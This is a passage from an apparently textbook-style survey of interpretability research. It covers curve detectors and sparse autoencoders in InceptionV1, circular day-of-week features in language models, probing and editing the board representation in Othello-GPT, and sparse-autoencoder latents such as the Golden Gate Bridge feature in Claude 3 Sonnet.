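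The causality claim can also stand without feature visualization, because the experiments with drawn curves change only one property at a time, although activations 24 standard deviations above average are far from ordinary too. The purity claim depends more on it. Many of the "unrelated" images were discounted because attribution drawings showed faint curves in them, and those drawings were themselves feature visualizations.

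### Latents in the gaps

The gaps between the ten tuning curves left it unclear whether the layer lacked those angles or encoded them in combinations of units. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five of the network's early layers. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation vector from a few entries, called latents, in a long learned list. For mixed3b, the autoencoder covered the branch where the curve units are concentrated and had eight times as many latents as the branch had units.

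Gorton tested the latents with the same kind of drawn curves. Some closely matched the known curve units, and others responded at angles in the gaps between those units. So the layer encoded those angles along directions that combine several units. The 2020 inventory was incomplete because it counted individual units.

The double curve units seemed likely cases of superposition. One of them, 3b:359, split mainly into three latents, one for each of its two angles and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. As the penalty increased, the third latent's maximum activation fell and the other two's rose. This is consistent with Gorton's suspicion, but it also means that the list of features depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

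Gorton called the work a very early report and offered examples rather than a systematic test. A later check also undermined the decision to train on one branch at a time. When an autoencoder covered all branches of mixed3b, even the most concentrated latents had only about 80 per cent of their positive weight in the original branch, so the earlier single-branch autoencoders must have missed some features. This is a smaller problem for curve latents than for most, because they were among the most concentrated.

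### Why one curve becomes many latents

It is hard to say how many curve latents there should be, because adding more always improves the reconstruction. Suppose a layer encodes the angle θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle, and an autoencoder may use only one latent at a time. With ten evenly spaced latents, the worst-placed point is 18 degrees from the nearest one, and the best possible reconstruction misses about 10 per cent of the point's squared length (sin² 18°). With 20 latents, the worst case is 9 degrees and the loss is about 2.4 per cent. The number of "curve features" therefore grows with the length of the autoencoder's list of latents, even though the layer itself has not changed.

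Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, proposed changing the basic element of the list. Their group includes Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers from 2020. In a block-sparse featurizer, each entry is a block of several directions, which together span a small region of activation space. To describe an activation vector x, it should ideally choose coordinates z₁, z₂ and so on, one short list for each block, that minimise

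½‖x − Σ z_g D_g‖² + λ × (the number of blocks in use),

where D_g contains the directions of block g. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second charges λ for every block with any non-zero coordinate, however many of its directions it needs. In the circle example, one block with two directions reproduces every angle perfectly for a single charge.

The length of z_g shows how strongly block g's feature is present, and its direction shows which version of the feature it is, such as the angle of the curve. Rotating the block's axes changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty, so individual axes don't have to be meaningful.

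Fel and colleagues derived this objective from three assumptions about how activations arise: each block is switched on independently with a small probability, every point inside a ball is equally likely when a block is on, and the noise is Gaussian. Under these assumptions, minimising the objective gives the most probable description of x. Finding the exact minimum is generally intractable, so they built three approximations. The one they used for the curves makes the directions within each block perpendicular and keeps only a fixed number of blocks, those with the largest coordinates overall.

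### Tests of the block method

They first tried the method on artificial data. They placed lines, circles, spheres, tori and similar shapes in random orientations in a larger space, and added together points from a few of them at a time. They had made the data themselves, so they knew what each shape contributed. The three block-sparse versions recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variance of the average shape, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered 53 per cent. The best achievable figure was 99 per cent.

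That is a fair test of whether the method works when its assumptions hold, but it can't show that real networks satisfy them. The scoring also favoured blocks because each shape had to be recovered from a single entry in the list. A single latent cannot trace out a circle, even if ten together do so quite well.

A real network has no known right answer to check against, so Fel and colleagues measured how many bits it takes to transmit an activation vector to a given accuracy. Many of those bits identify which entries are active. Specifying 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, whereas specifying 30 active latents out of 3,000 takes about 239, although both involve 30 directions. Larger blocks need fewer bits for identification but more coordinates. For DINOv3, a recent vision model, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. When blocks could have up to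 16 directions, each used about three on average.

They also checked one block in DINOv3 against a known physical quantity, the amount of light on an object. They rendered twelve 3D models, such as a rabbit and a teapot, while moving a simulated sun around them. The block's strength followed the amount of light for every object and at every height of the sun.

### The curve manifold and its harmonics

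In InceptionV1, Fel and colleagues found a single block that stays active for curves at every angle. As a drawn curve rotates through 360 degrees, the block's contribution to the activation vector moves along a closed loop. They call this loop a curve manifold. A manifold is a smooth shape such as a line, a circle or the surface of a ball. On their account, the ten units and Gorton's latents each capture part of this manifold.

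The loop is more complicated than a flat circle. It can be split into harmonics. The first completes one cycle as the curve rotates through 360 degrees, the second completes two, and so on. The first three harmonics account for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the block's variance, and higher ones for the remaining 11 per cent.

The second harmonic is the same for any two curves 180 degrees apart. Suppose a unit's total input is a cos θ + b cos 2θ, where θ is the curve's angular distance from the unit's main angle. With a = 1 and b = 0, the input is 1 at the main angle and −1 at the opposite one, so after the ReLU the unit responds to only one of them. With a = 0.2 and b = 1, the inputs are 1.2 and 0.8, and it responds to both. The 2020 group had seen weak "echoes" at the opposite angle among curve units in earlier layers, and the responses of some families of units repeat completely every 180 degrees.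 Fel and colleagues conclude that those families respond to the second harmonic.

This explanation is partly true by definition, because any response that repeats every 180 degrees can contain only even-numbered harmonics. The empirical finding is that the second harmonic is large. Harmonics can describe any closed loop, so Fel and colleagues compared the spectrum with a random baseline, and they report that the two are far apart.

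### Days of the week on a circle

Language models also have features that need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) first defines such features, because any two ordinary features can be combined and called two-dimensional. It counts a feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that are never active together, like separate indicators for different dog breeds.

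A sparse autoencoder splits a circle into many latents, so to find such features they grouped latents with similar directions and looked at the activations that each group reconstructs. In two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found days of the week and months of the year arranged in order around circles. GPT-2's days ranked 9th among 1,000 groups on a combined score for irreducibility, and its months ranked 28th. Most high-scoring groups had no obvious interpretation, so it is unclear how common features like these are.

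They then tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly. In its early layers, the researchers replaced the point for one day with the point for another and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. This changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector did. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it answered only 8 of 49 correctly, barely better than the 7 expected from guessing. A model can therefore have an orderly representation and still be unable to use it for a task that seems to suit it.

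Even if a model places the seven days of the week on a circle, the positions between the days may not represent anything. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that they do in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the points about as far.

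Steering gave a clearer answer. Gupta and colleagues used prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation halfway towards the next day. This changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. An equally large push in a direction outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours. When they steered around the circle in an early layer, the model's behaviour stayed nearly constant close to each day and changed quickly between days. They conclude that the circle holds seven separate states and that researchers added the smooth line joining them.

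Their conclusion weakens the idea of a continuous week, but the seven states still need two dimensions to form a circle. It also leaves part of the linear representation hypothesis intact, because the circle lies in a plane, and the component in that plane adds to the rest of the activation vector as usual.

Unlike weekdays, curves vary continuously. A line in a photograph can bend at any angle, so ordinary pictures produce activations between those for 30 and 40 degrees. Gupta and colleagues left continuous properties, such as colour, for later work.

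### Do the accounts conflict?

Most of the apparent disagreement arises because the accounts count different things. The curve manifold is the path that the units' activations trace as a curve rotates, so it does not exist separately from the units. Ten evenly spaced units with tuning curves of the same shape would trace a closed loop, and that shape would determine the strength of each harmonic. The harmonics alone therefore can't show that the manifold is more basic than the units.

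Gorton's latents fit the same picture, as directions that point towards particular stretches of the loop. They also correct the account based on units, which missed some angles that the layer encodes.

Fel and colleagues argue that the division into many curve features is an artefact of the tool and not a property of the network, a claim that remains in dispute. It is convincing for latents, since their number depends on the length of the list and the strength of the penalty, but less convincing for units. The ten units were in the network before anyone applied a tool to it, the ReLU acts on each of them separately, and the next layer has a separate set of weights for each. Predicting the effect of deleting 3b:379 requires knowing about that unit, and a description of the whole loop would not be enough.

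The evidence for all three accounts mostly concerns what activates the curve detectors. How later layers use them is less clear, although Olah and colleagues observed that circle and spiral detectors have weights from the curve units suited to detecting those shapes. Gupta and colleagues' steering test could provide more evidence. An experimenter would push the activations along the loop from one unit's angle to the next and measure the response of the circle detectors. A smooth response would suggest that later layers use the angle as a continuous quantity, while a response in steps would suggest that they treat it as a small set of separate cases, as Llama does with the days of the week.

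## Board squares in an Othello network: what can be read out and what is used

A network trained on the board game Othello makes it easier to study how later layers use a feature, because the rules determine exactly how the output should change when one square changes.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and all trapped discs then flip to that colour. A disc can flip many times in a game, so working out the legal moves from a list of past moves takes some computation.

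In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has eight layers, and its activation vectors have 512 coordinates. Given a list of moves, each written as one of 60 symbols, it predicts the next move. Nothing in the data indicates that the symbols stand for squares, that some squares are neighbours or that discs have colours. Training reduced the share of top predictions that were illegal from 93 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Li and colleagues also trained a copy without the games that begin with one particular opening move, which make up a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so memorised games can't explain the result.

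### Reading the board with a probe

To look for a board inside the network, Li and colleagues ran games through it and recorded the activation vector x at the latest move, in one layer at a time. A short program worked out the true board. For each square, they then trained a linear probe,

p(x) = softmax(Wx),

where W is a matrix with three rows, for "black", "white" and "empty". Each row is a direction, so Wx contains three projections, and the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusted only W and left Othello-GPT frozen. They used four-fifths of the data for training and the rest for testing.

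The linear probes were wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares in every layer, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent for a network with random weights. A probe with a hidden layer, softmax(W₁ReLU(W₂x)), had an error of only 1.7 per cent in the best layer, while its error on the random network stayed above 25 per cent. Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board, but in an essentially nonlinear way.

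Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, went back to the linear probe and changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is.

| Probe | Accuracy in the worst layer | Accuracy in the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
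| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

To see why the reversal happens, let m be +1 for my discs and −1 for yours, and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc's colour is m × t, where +1 means black. If the network encodes m along a direction d, black discs are encoded towards +d on black's turns and towards −d on white's, so no single direction can pick out black throughout a game. A hidden layer can combine m with t to get the colour. The same obstacle prevented a linear network from answering all the questions about the family trees.

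The linear black/white probe that scored 75 per cent had probably found which squares were occupied and almost nothing about the colour of the discs. About 53 per cent of squares are empty, averaged over a game, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would score 53 + 47/2, or about 76 per cent.

In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are the natural labels, because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues drew a broader lesson about projecting human preconceptions onto a network, using the example of an imagined unit whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The unit encodes distance nonlinearly but linearly encodes squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity. Whether a feature looks linear therefore depends partly on the label the researcher chose.

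### When the probe does the work

A list of moves determines the board, so a powerful enough classifier could reconstruct the board from any activations that preserve the moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that the original nonlinear probes, rather than the network, may have computed the board. The poor scores on the random network partly answer this concern, and the linear result answers it better, because a weighted sum can't work out a series of flips. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) provide further support in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello and matched activations to boards with up to 99 per cent accuracy, using an unsupervised method, which has no labelled examples to learn from.

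Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a general check for this problem. They studied probes that read parts of speech from the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same in every context, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the tags. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so the probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

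| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units could memorise arbitrary tags nearly as well as it could predict real ones, so its score of 97.3 is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

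*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags don't behave like linguistic ones. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is to memorise each word's tag. The criticism is fair and suggests designing each control around the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether transplanting an activation vector from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among vectors from the same position.

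One shortcut for predicting the board in Othello is to remember who placed each disc and ignore the flips. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on that information, without Othello-GPT's activations, and they got 80 per cent of squares right. The linear black/white probe scored 74 per cent in Garg's replication, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. With the "mine" and "yours" labels, the shortcut reached 81 per cent and the linear probe 98.6 per cent, closing about 92 per cent of the gap between the shortcut and a perfect score.

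### Information that later layers discard

Even a selective probe can find information that has no effect on the output. In the two-pixel network, the head adds the activations, so it gives a picture and its mirror image the same output. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* that, in ReLU networks generally, two groups of inputs can be perfectly separable in a middle layer and still get the same output from a later layer, for example if a large negative bias sets all of that layer's units to zero.

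They propose looking for features in "centroids" instead of activations. For a given input, the centroid of the later layers is the sum of the rows of their Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the layers' outputs with respect to their input activations. Each entry of the centroid is the rate at which the sum of the outputs changes as one activation increases. In the two-pixel network, raising either activation by one raises the head's sum by one, so the centroid is (1, 1) for both pictures. A probe trained on these centroids can't tell which side is brighter, which is the correct result because the head ignores that feature.

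However, the answer depends on where the measurement starts. If it starts from the pixels and covers the whole network, the centroids of the two pictures are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the distinction returns. Walker and colleagues also tested the idea on pictures of clothes, varying how closely the colour matched the type of garment. They report that centroids were less likely than activations to reveal colour as a feature when the network was not using it.

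### Changing the board inside the network

A more direct way to find out whether the network uses its board is to change the board and look at the predicted moves. Li and colleagues kept the nonlinear probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activations by gradient descent:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where α is the step size and L is the probe's error when its target is the real board with one square altered. They repeated the step until the probe reported the altered board, and then let Othello-GPT finish its computation from the edited activations. The list of moves in the input stayed the same.

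An error was either an illegal move among the network's top N predictions or a legal move missing from them, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Another 1,000 boards had positions that no legal game can reach, so the network could not have seen them in training. On these boards, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

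Labelling squares "mine", "yours" or "empty" made the edit much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the direction for one of these labels to the activations in each layer. Changing a disc's colour this way cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc cut them from 2.73 to 0.02. They also found a direction for "this disc has just flipped". Subtracting it also changed the predicted moves, but less reliably.

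These results show more than probe accuracy does. As Joshi and colleagues point out, a probe can succeed because something in earlier layers affects both the activations it reads and the output, even if those activations don't affect the output themselves. The Othello experiments kept the input fixed and edited only the activations, so the edits must have caused the change in output. The edits also made the network predict the legal moves of one particular board, whereas random damage would have spoiled its predictions.

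The editing experiments do not show that the network always works out the legal moves from its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues checked which layer first had the whole board right and which first had all the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes had the moves right at an earlier layer than the board. This became more common towards the end, when most empty squares are legal anyway. The network may have simpler ways to find the legal moves in those positions. Editing the board representation still worked in late positions, so the network probably uses several methods at once. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier research by saying that the network first updates the board and then derives the legal moves from it. That description seems to fit the middle of a game better than the end.

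The edits also work best when they cover several layers. Li and colleagues found that the layer after an edit sometimes restored the original disc. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the board to notes on scratch paper that several layers write and read. On this view, it is easier to read the board from a single layer than to control it from there.

In other networks, a probe can read the board even though the board representation has much less effect on the predicted move. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports that, in models trained on board-game moves, the direction that most changes the probe's reading of the board was almost perpendicular to the direction that most changes the predicted move, so a small step along either one would barely affect what the other controls. Training the models to make the board easier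 to probe also hardly improved the legality of their moves. The causal test done on Othello-GPT therefore needs to be repeated for each new model, even if a probe works equally well there.

### Learning new tasks from 100 examples

A network that encodes the board and uses it to predict moves might still not rely on the board when it learns something else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with a method they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when the data fit several. Despite the name, the method doesn't involve reading activations.

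Researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a pre-trained network on 100 move sequences labelled according to the boards they produce. They did this 100 times with new labels and compared the networks' predictions on other sequences. A network that generalises by board should always give the same prediction for two sequences that lead to the same board, and its predictions for sequences that lead to different boards should agree only by chance. One score measures how consistent the predictions are when the board is the same, and the other measures how well the network distinguishes different boards. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are necessary because a network that always answered 0 would score perfectly on the first.

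The "untrained" figures below are for networks that started the small tasks from random weights.

| Network | Respects the board: untrained, pre-trained | Distinguishes boards: untrained, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.71, 0.70 | 0.84, 0.62 |
| RNN | 0.23, 0.63 | 0.99, 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.68, 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.30, 0.68 | 0.93, 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.69 |

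Pre-training on Othello made four of the five networks (all but the transformer) more consistent about sequences that lead to the same board, but it made all five worse at telling different boards apart.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves, which is all that pre-training had required them to predict. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and in all the networks such pairs received matching predictions more often than pairs with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

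This is consistent with the editing experiments. Vafa and colleagues trained their own 12-layer transformer, whose top prediction was legal about 90 per cent of the time, so it predicted legal moves less reliably than Othello-GPT. But both results could hold for a single network. A probe score of 99 per cent means that the board can be recovered from the activations, which may also encode the latest move, the order of play and the legal replies. With only 100 examples, fine-tuning can fit the labels using any of these. Editing the board representation shows that it matters for the original task, but doesn't show which features a new task will use.

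The scores did help to predict transfer. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on three new questions about the board, such as whether black or white had more discs, and networks with better scores generally learned them better. If a network encodes squares as "mine" and "yours", the question about black and white is awkward because the colour that counts as "mine" changes with every turn. A weighted sum of the encoded squares would be enough to answer "Do I have more discs than you?" Using black and white as labels, which made the results of the first linear probes misleading, could therefore also make a new task harder to learn.

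Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied to a different experiment in the same paper and didn't address Othello. In that experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets, which it did almost perfectly. After they fine-tuned it to predict forces, its answers implied a different and meaningless law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. Liu and colleagues blamed the set-up, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started each bin with an unrelated random vector. Even after training, those vectors reflected the true positions only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training data, a transformer learned to fit elliptical orbits. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed a representation of Newtonian forces. Othello moves are already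 discrete, so switching to continuous coordinates has no obvious counterpart there, and a network limited to recent moves would lose information it needs to reconstruct the board.

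## The Golden Gate Bridge feature: sparse autoencoders on a language model

Researchers could read the board from Othello-GPT with a linear probe only after they had found the right labels. The properties that a large language model encodes are much harder to guess in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels because it learns its latents from the activations alone. Researchers then try to work out what each latent means, and a latent is only a candidate feature until tests support it.

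The best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found it among millions of others in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into a list of strengths, one for each latent:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ).

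The second, the decoder, rebuilds x by adding up the latents' directions dᵢ in proportion to those strengths:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

The language model stays frozen while training adjusts the SAE's weights, biases and directions to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

averaged over a very large number of activation vectors. (This form assumes that every dᵢ has length 1.) The first term is the reconstruction error, as in the block-sparse objective for curves. The second, known as an L1 penalty, charges λ for each unit of strength and so pushes most strengths to zero.

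The rock-paper-scissors triangle shows why the penalty is necessary. Its three directions add up to zero, so raising all three strengths by the same amount leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Suppose x contains only rock, at strength 1, and λ is 0.2.

| Strengths of rock, paper, scissors | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
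| 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The first two descriptions reconstruct x perfectly, but the one that uses only rock has a lower penalty. The third has the lowest total because reducing rock's strength by 0.1 lowers the penalty by 0.02 and adds only 0.01 to the error. An encoder can produce the third description in one step, with the three directions as its weights and −0.1 as each bias. Before the ReLU, its values are 0.9, −0.6 and −0.6, and the ReLU sets the last two to zero.

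Researchers call this systematic underestimate shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues believed that it significantly harmed their SAEs. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. With k = 1 and no biases, the example gives exactly 1, 0, 0. The drawback is that TopK allows the same number of active latents for every input, however many features the input contains. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) uses TopK on a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity.

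A real SAE also has to learn the directions, and the data may not contain enough information to identify them. If rock and paper always occurred together at equal strength, every activation vector would be a multiple of (1, 0), and the data would not show that it had two parts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes more generally that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate features that always occur together. The L1 penalty even encourages merging them, since it is λ for one latent along (1, 0) and 2λ for two separate ones.

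### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) began with a one-layer transformer that had 512 units to explain. One unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

They had first tried to avoid the problem by training networks in which very few units were active at once, but the units remained polysemantic. A small calculation shows why. Suppose four equally likely situations are each followed by a different word, and the network has one unit that is either on or off. If the unit is on only in the first situation, the network can predict that word with certainty but must split its probability evenly among three words elsewhere, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit is on in the first two, the network always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is ln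 2, or about 0.69. The network therefore predicts better when the unit has two meanings, even though nothing is in superposition.

So they left the transformer unchanged and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its activation vectors. They deliberately chose a weak method because a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the transformer itself could not access, whereas an SAE is about as powerful as one of the transformer's own layers. An independent group reported similar work at about the same time in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

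One latent responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 per cent of the training text, but 81 per cent of the text on which the latent was active and 98 per cent of the text on which it was strongly active. Setting the latent to zero made the transformer worse at predicting Arabic characters. The unit that matched the latent most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so a search through individual units would have missed the Arabic feature. Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer from different random weights, and its SAE contained a latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original Arabic latent.

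It was unclear whether this would work on a large commercial model. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. Many latents were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Latents in the list | Dead | Working latents, approximately | Latents for San Francisco |
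|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token, and together they explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The rest remained in an error term.

The lists were also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but even the longest list had latents for only about 60 per cent of them. The researchers thought it quite likely that the model had orders of magnitude more features than they had found, and that finding them all with existing methods would take more computing power than training the model had.

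### What activates the Golden Gate Bridge latent

The Golden Gate Bridge latent is number 31,164,353 in the largest SAE. Almost all the texts that activate it most strongly mention the bridge. Texts about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments activate it more weakly. When Templeton and colleagues tested the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, this latent had the highest average activation in each one. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained no images.

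To measure specificity, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score about 1,000 passages on which the latent was active, using a scale from 0 to 3. A score of 0 meant the bridge was irrelevant to the whole passage, 1 meant it was only vaguely related or not near the activating words, 2 meant it was loosely related to those words, and 3 meant the label described them cleanly. The strongest activations all fitted the label well, and the scores fell as activation weakened.

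The weaker matches might occur because the model uses a low activation to represent a related idea or low confidence, because overlapping directions interfere with one another, or because the SAE separated the features imperfectly. Templeton and colleagues did not determine which explanation was correct, but they argued, as the OpenAI group had about curve detectors, that strong activations matter most.

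As with the curve detectors, specificity does not establish sensitivity, which is how often the latent is active when the bridge is present. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to measure because they had no unbiased way to generate texts about a concept. The Wikipedia sentences are a useful check, but there were only a few. The researchers had also chosen this latent as an example because its meaning was easy to state, so its scores are weak evidence about a typical latent.

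### Steering with the latent

To steer the model, Templeton and colleagues fixed a latent's strength at a chosen value α for every token. They let the SAE reconstruct the activation vector, changed that one strength, and added back the part of the vector that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The result is

x′ = x + (α − fᵢ)dᵢ,

so fixing the strength amounts to adding a multiple of the latent's direction. With the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest observed strength, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

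The researchers had labelled the latent only from what activates it, so its effect on behaviour is separate evidence for the label. But that evidence comes from a very unusual state of the model. Interesting effects typically required setting the latent above its maximum in ordinary text, and at around 100 times that maximum, the model usually produced nonsense. The researchers suspected that large values were necessary because they changed one latent at a time, whereas related latents normally become active together. The experiment doesn't show how much the latent contributes to the model's output when someone merely mentions the bridge.

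Another latent responded to computer functions that add numbers, including functions that do so only by calling another function. The researchers gave Claude code that multiplied 1 by 2, and Claude correctly answered 2. When they fixed the addition latent at five times its maximum, Claude answered 3 and said that the function returned a sum. As with the edited Othello boards, the error was the specific one expected from the latent's label, and random damage would be unlikely to produce it.

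Removing a latent tests its role at ordinary strengths. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a sentence in which John wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", and set each active latent to zero in turn. Of the two that contributed most to the answer "sad", one represented a wish to be alone and the other represented sadness. Some of the most active latents mattered less, such as one that responded to the word "be" in phrases like "want to be". Activation was a poor guide to a latent's effect on the answer. Across this sentence and one other, its correlation with the effect of removing the latent was only 0.12. An estimate that needs less computation, which multiplies the activation by how sensitive the answer is to that latent's direction, had a correlation of 0.81 with the same effect.

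### Labels written by language models

Nobody can inspect millions of latents by hand. An early automatic method, *Network Dissection* (2017) by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, labelled units in image classifiers. It used pictures in which people had outlined objects, materials and textures. Each unit was given the concept whose outlines best overlapped the regions where the unit was most active, so the method could assign only concepts that someone had already annotated.

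Researchers now usually show a language model some texts that activate a latent and ask it to write a label. A second model call then scores the label on texts that were not used to write it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three scoring methods. In simulation, the scoring model uses the label to predict the latent's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In detection, the model only judges which texts contain something that activates the latent. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activate the latent. Detection and fuzzing take much less compute than simulation.

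Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random latents with 100 random units, using Claude 3 Opus to write and test the labels. The latents were significantly easier to label on average. In a random sample of latents, 82 per cent had no correlation above 0.3 with any unit in an earlier layer, so most were not just copies of units.

A label can score well and still be wrong about how broad the feature is. Suppose someone labels the Golden Gate Bridge latent "bridges" and runs a detection test with 100 texts that activate the latent and 100 random texts that do not. The scoring model would accept all of the first group, since the Golden Gate is a bridge, and reject nearly all of the second, since random texts rarely mention bridges, so the label would score almost perfectly. Only texts about other bridges would expose the mistake. A label can also be too narrow, and a test that uses only the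 strongest activations will miss related landmarks that activate the latent weakly.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) deal with this by treating each latent as a classifier for the label. Precision is the share of texts that match the label among those that activate the latent, and recall is the share that activate the latent among those that match the label. Their score is the harmonic mean of the two, F1, adjusted for how common each label is. In a hypothetical collection with 2,000 texts about bridges, the latent is active on exactly the 100 about the Golden Gate, 10 of which describe it in fog.

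| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| The Golden Gate Bridge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The Golden Gate Bridge in fog | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Like *Network Dissection*, this method is limited by its need for reliably labeled data. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, with users' tags as the labels.

Without annotated data, researchers can still invent cases to test which of two labels fits better. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that was active on a misspelled variable name in Python code. "Python error" was too narrow a label because the latent responded to the same mistake in two other programming languages, and "spelling mistake" was wrong because it did not respond to the misspelling in ordinary English. It also responded to division by zero, which involves no misspelling, and they settled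 on "errors in code". They suspected that other latents represented other kinds of errors, so even this label may be too broad.

### Splitting and absorption

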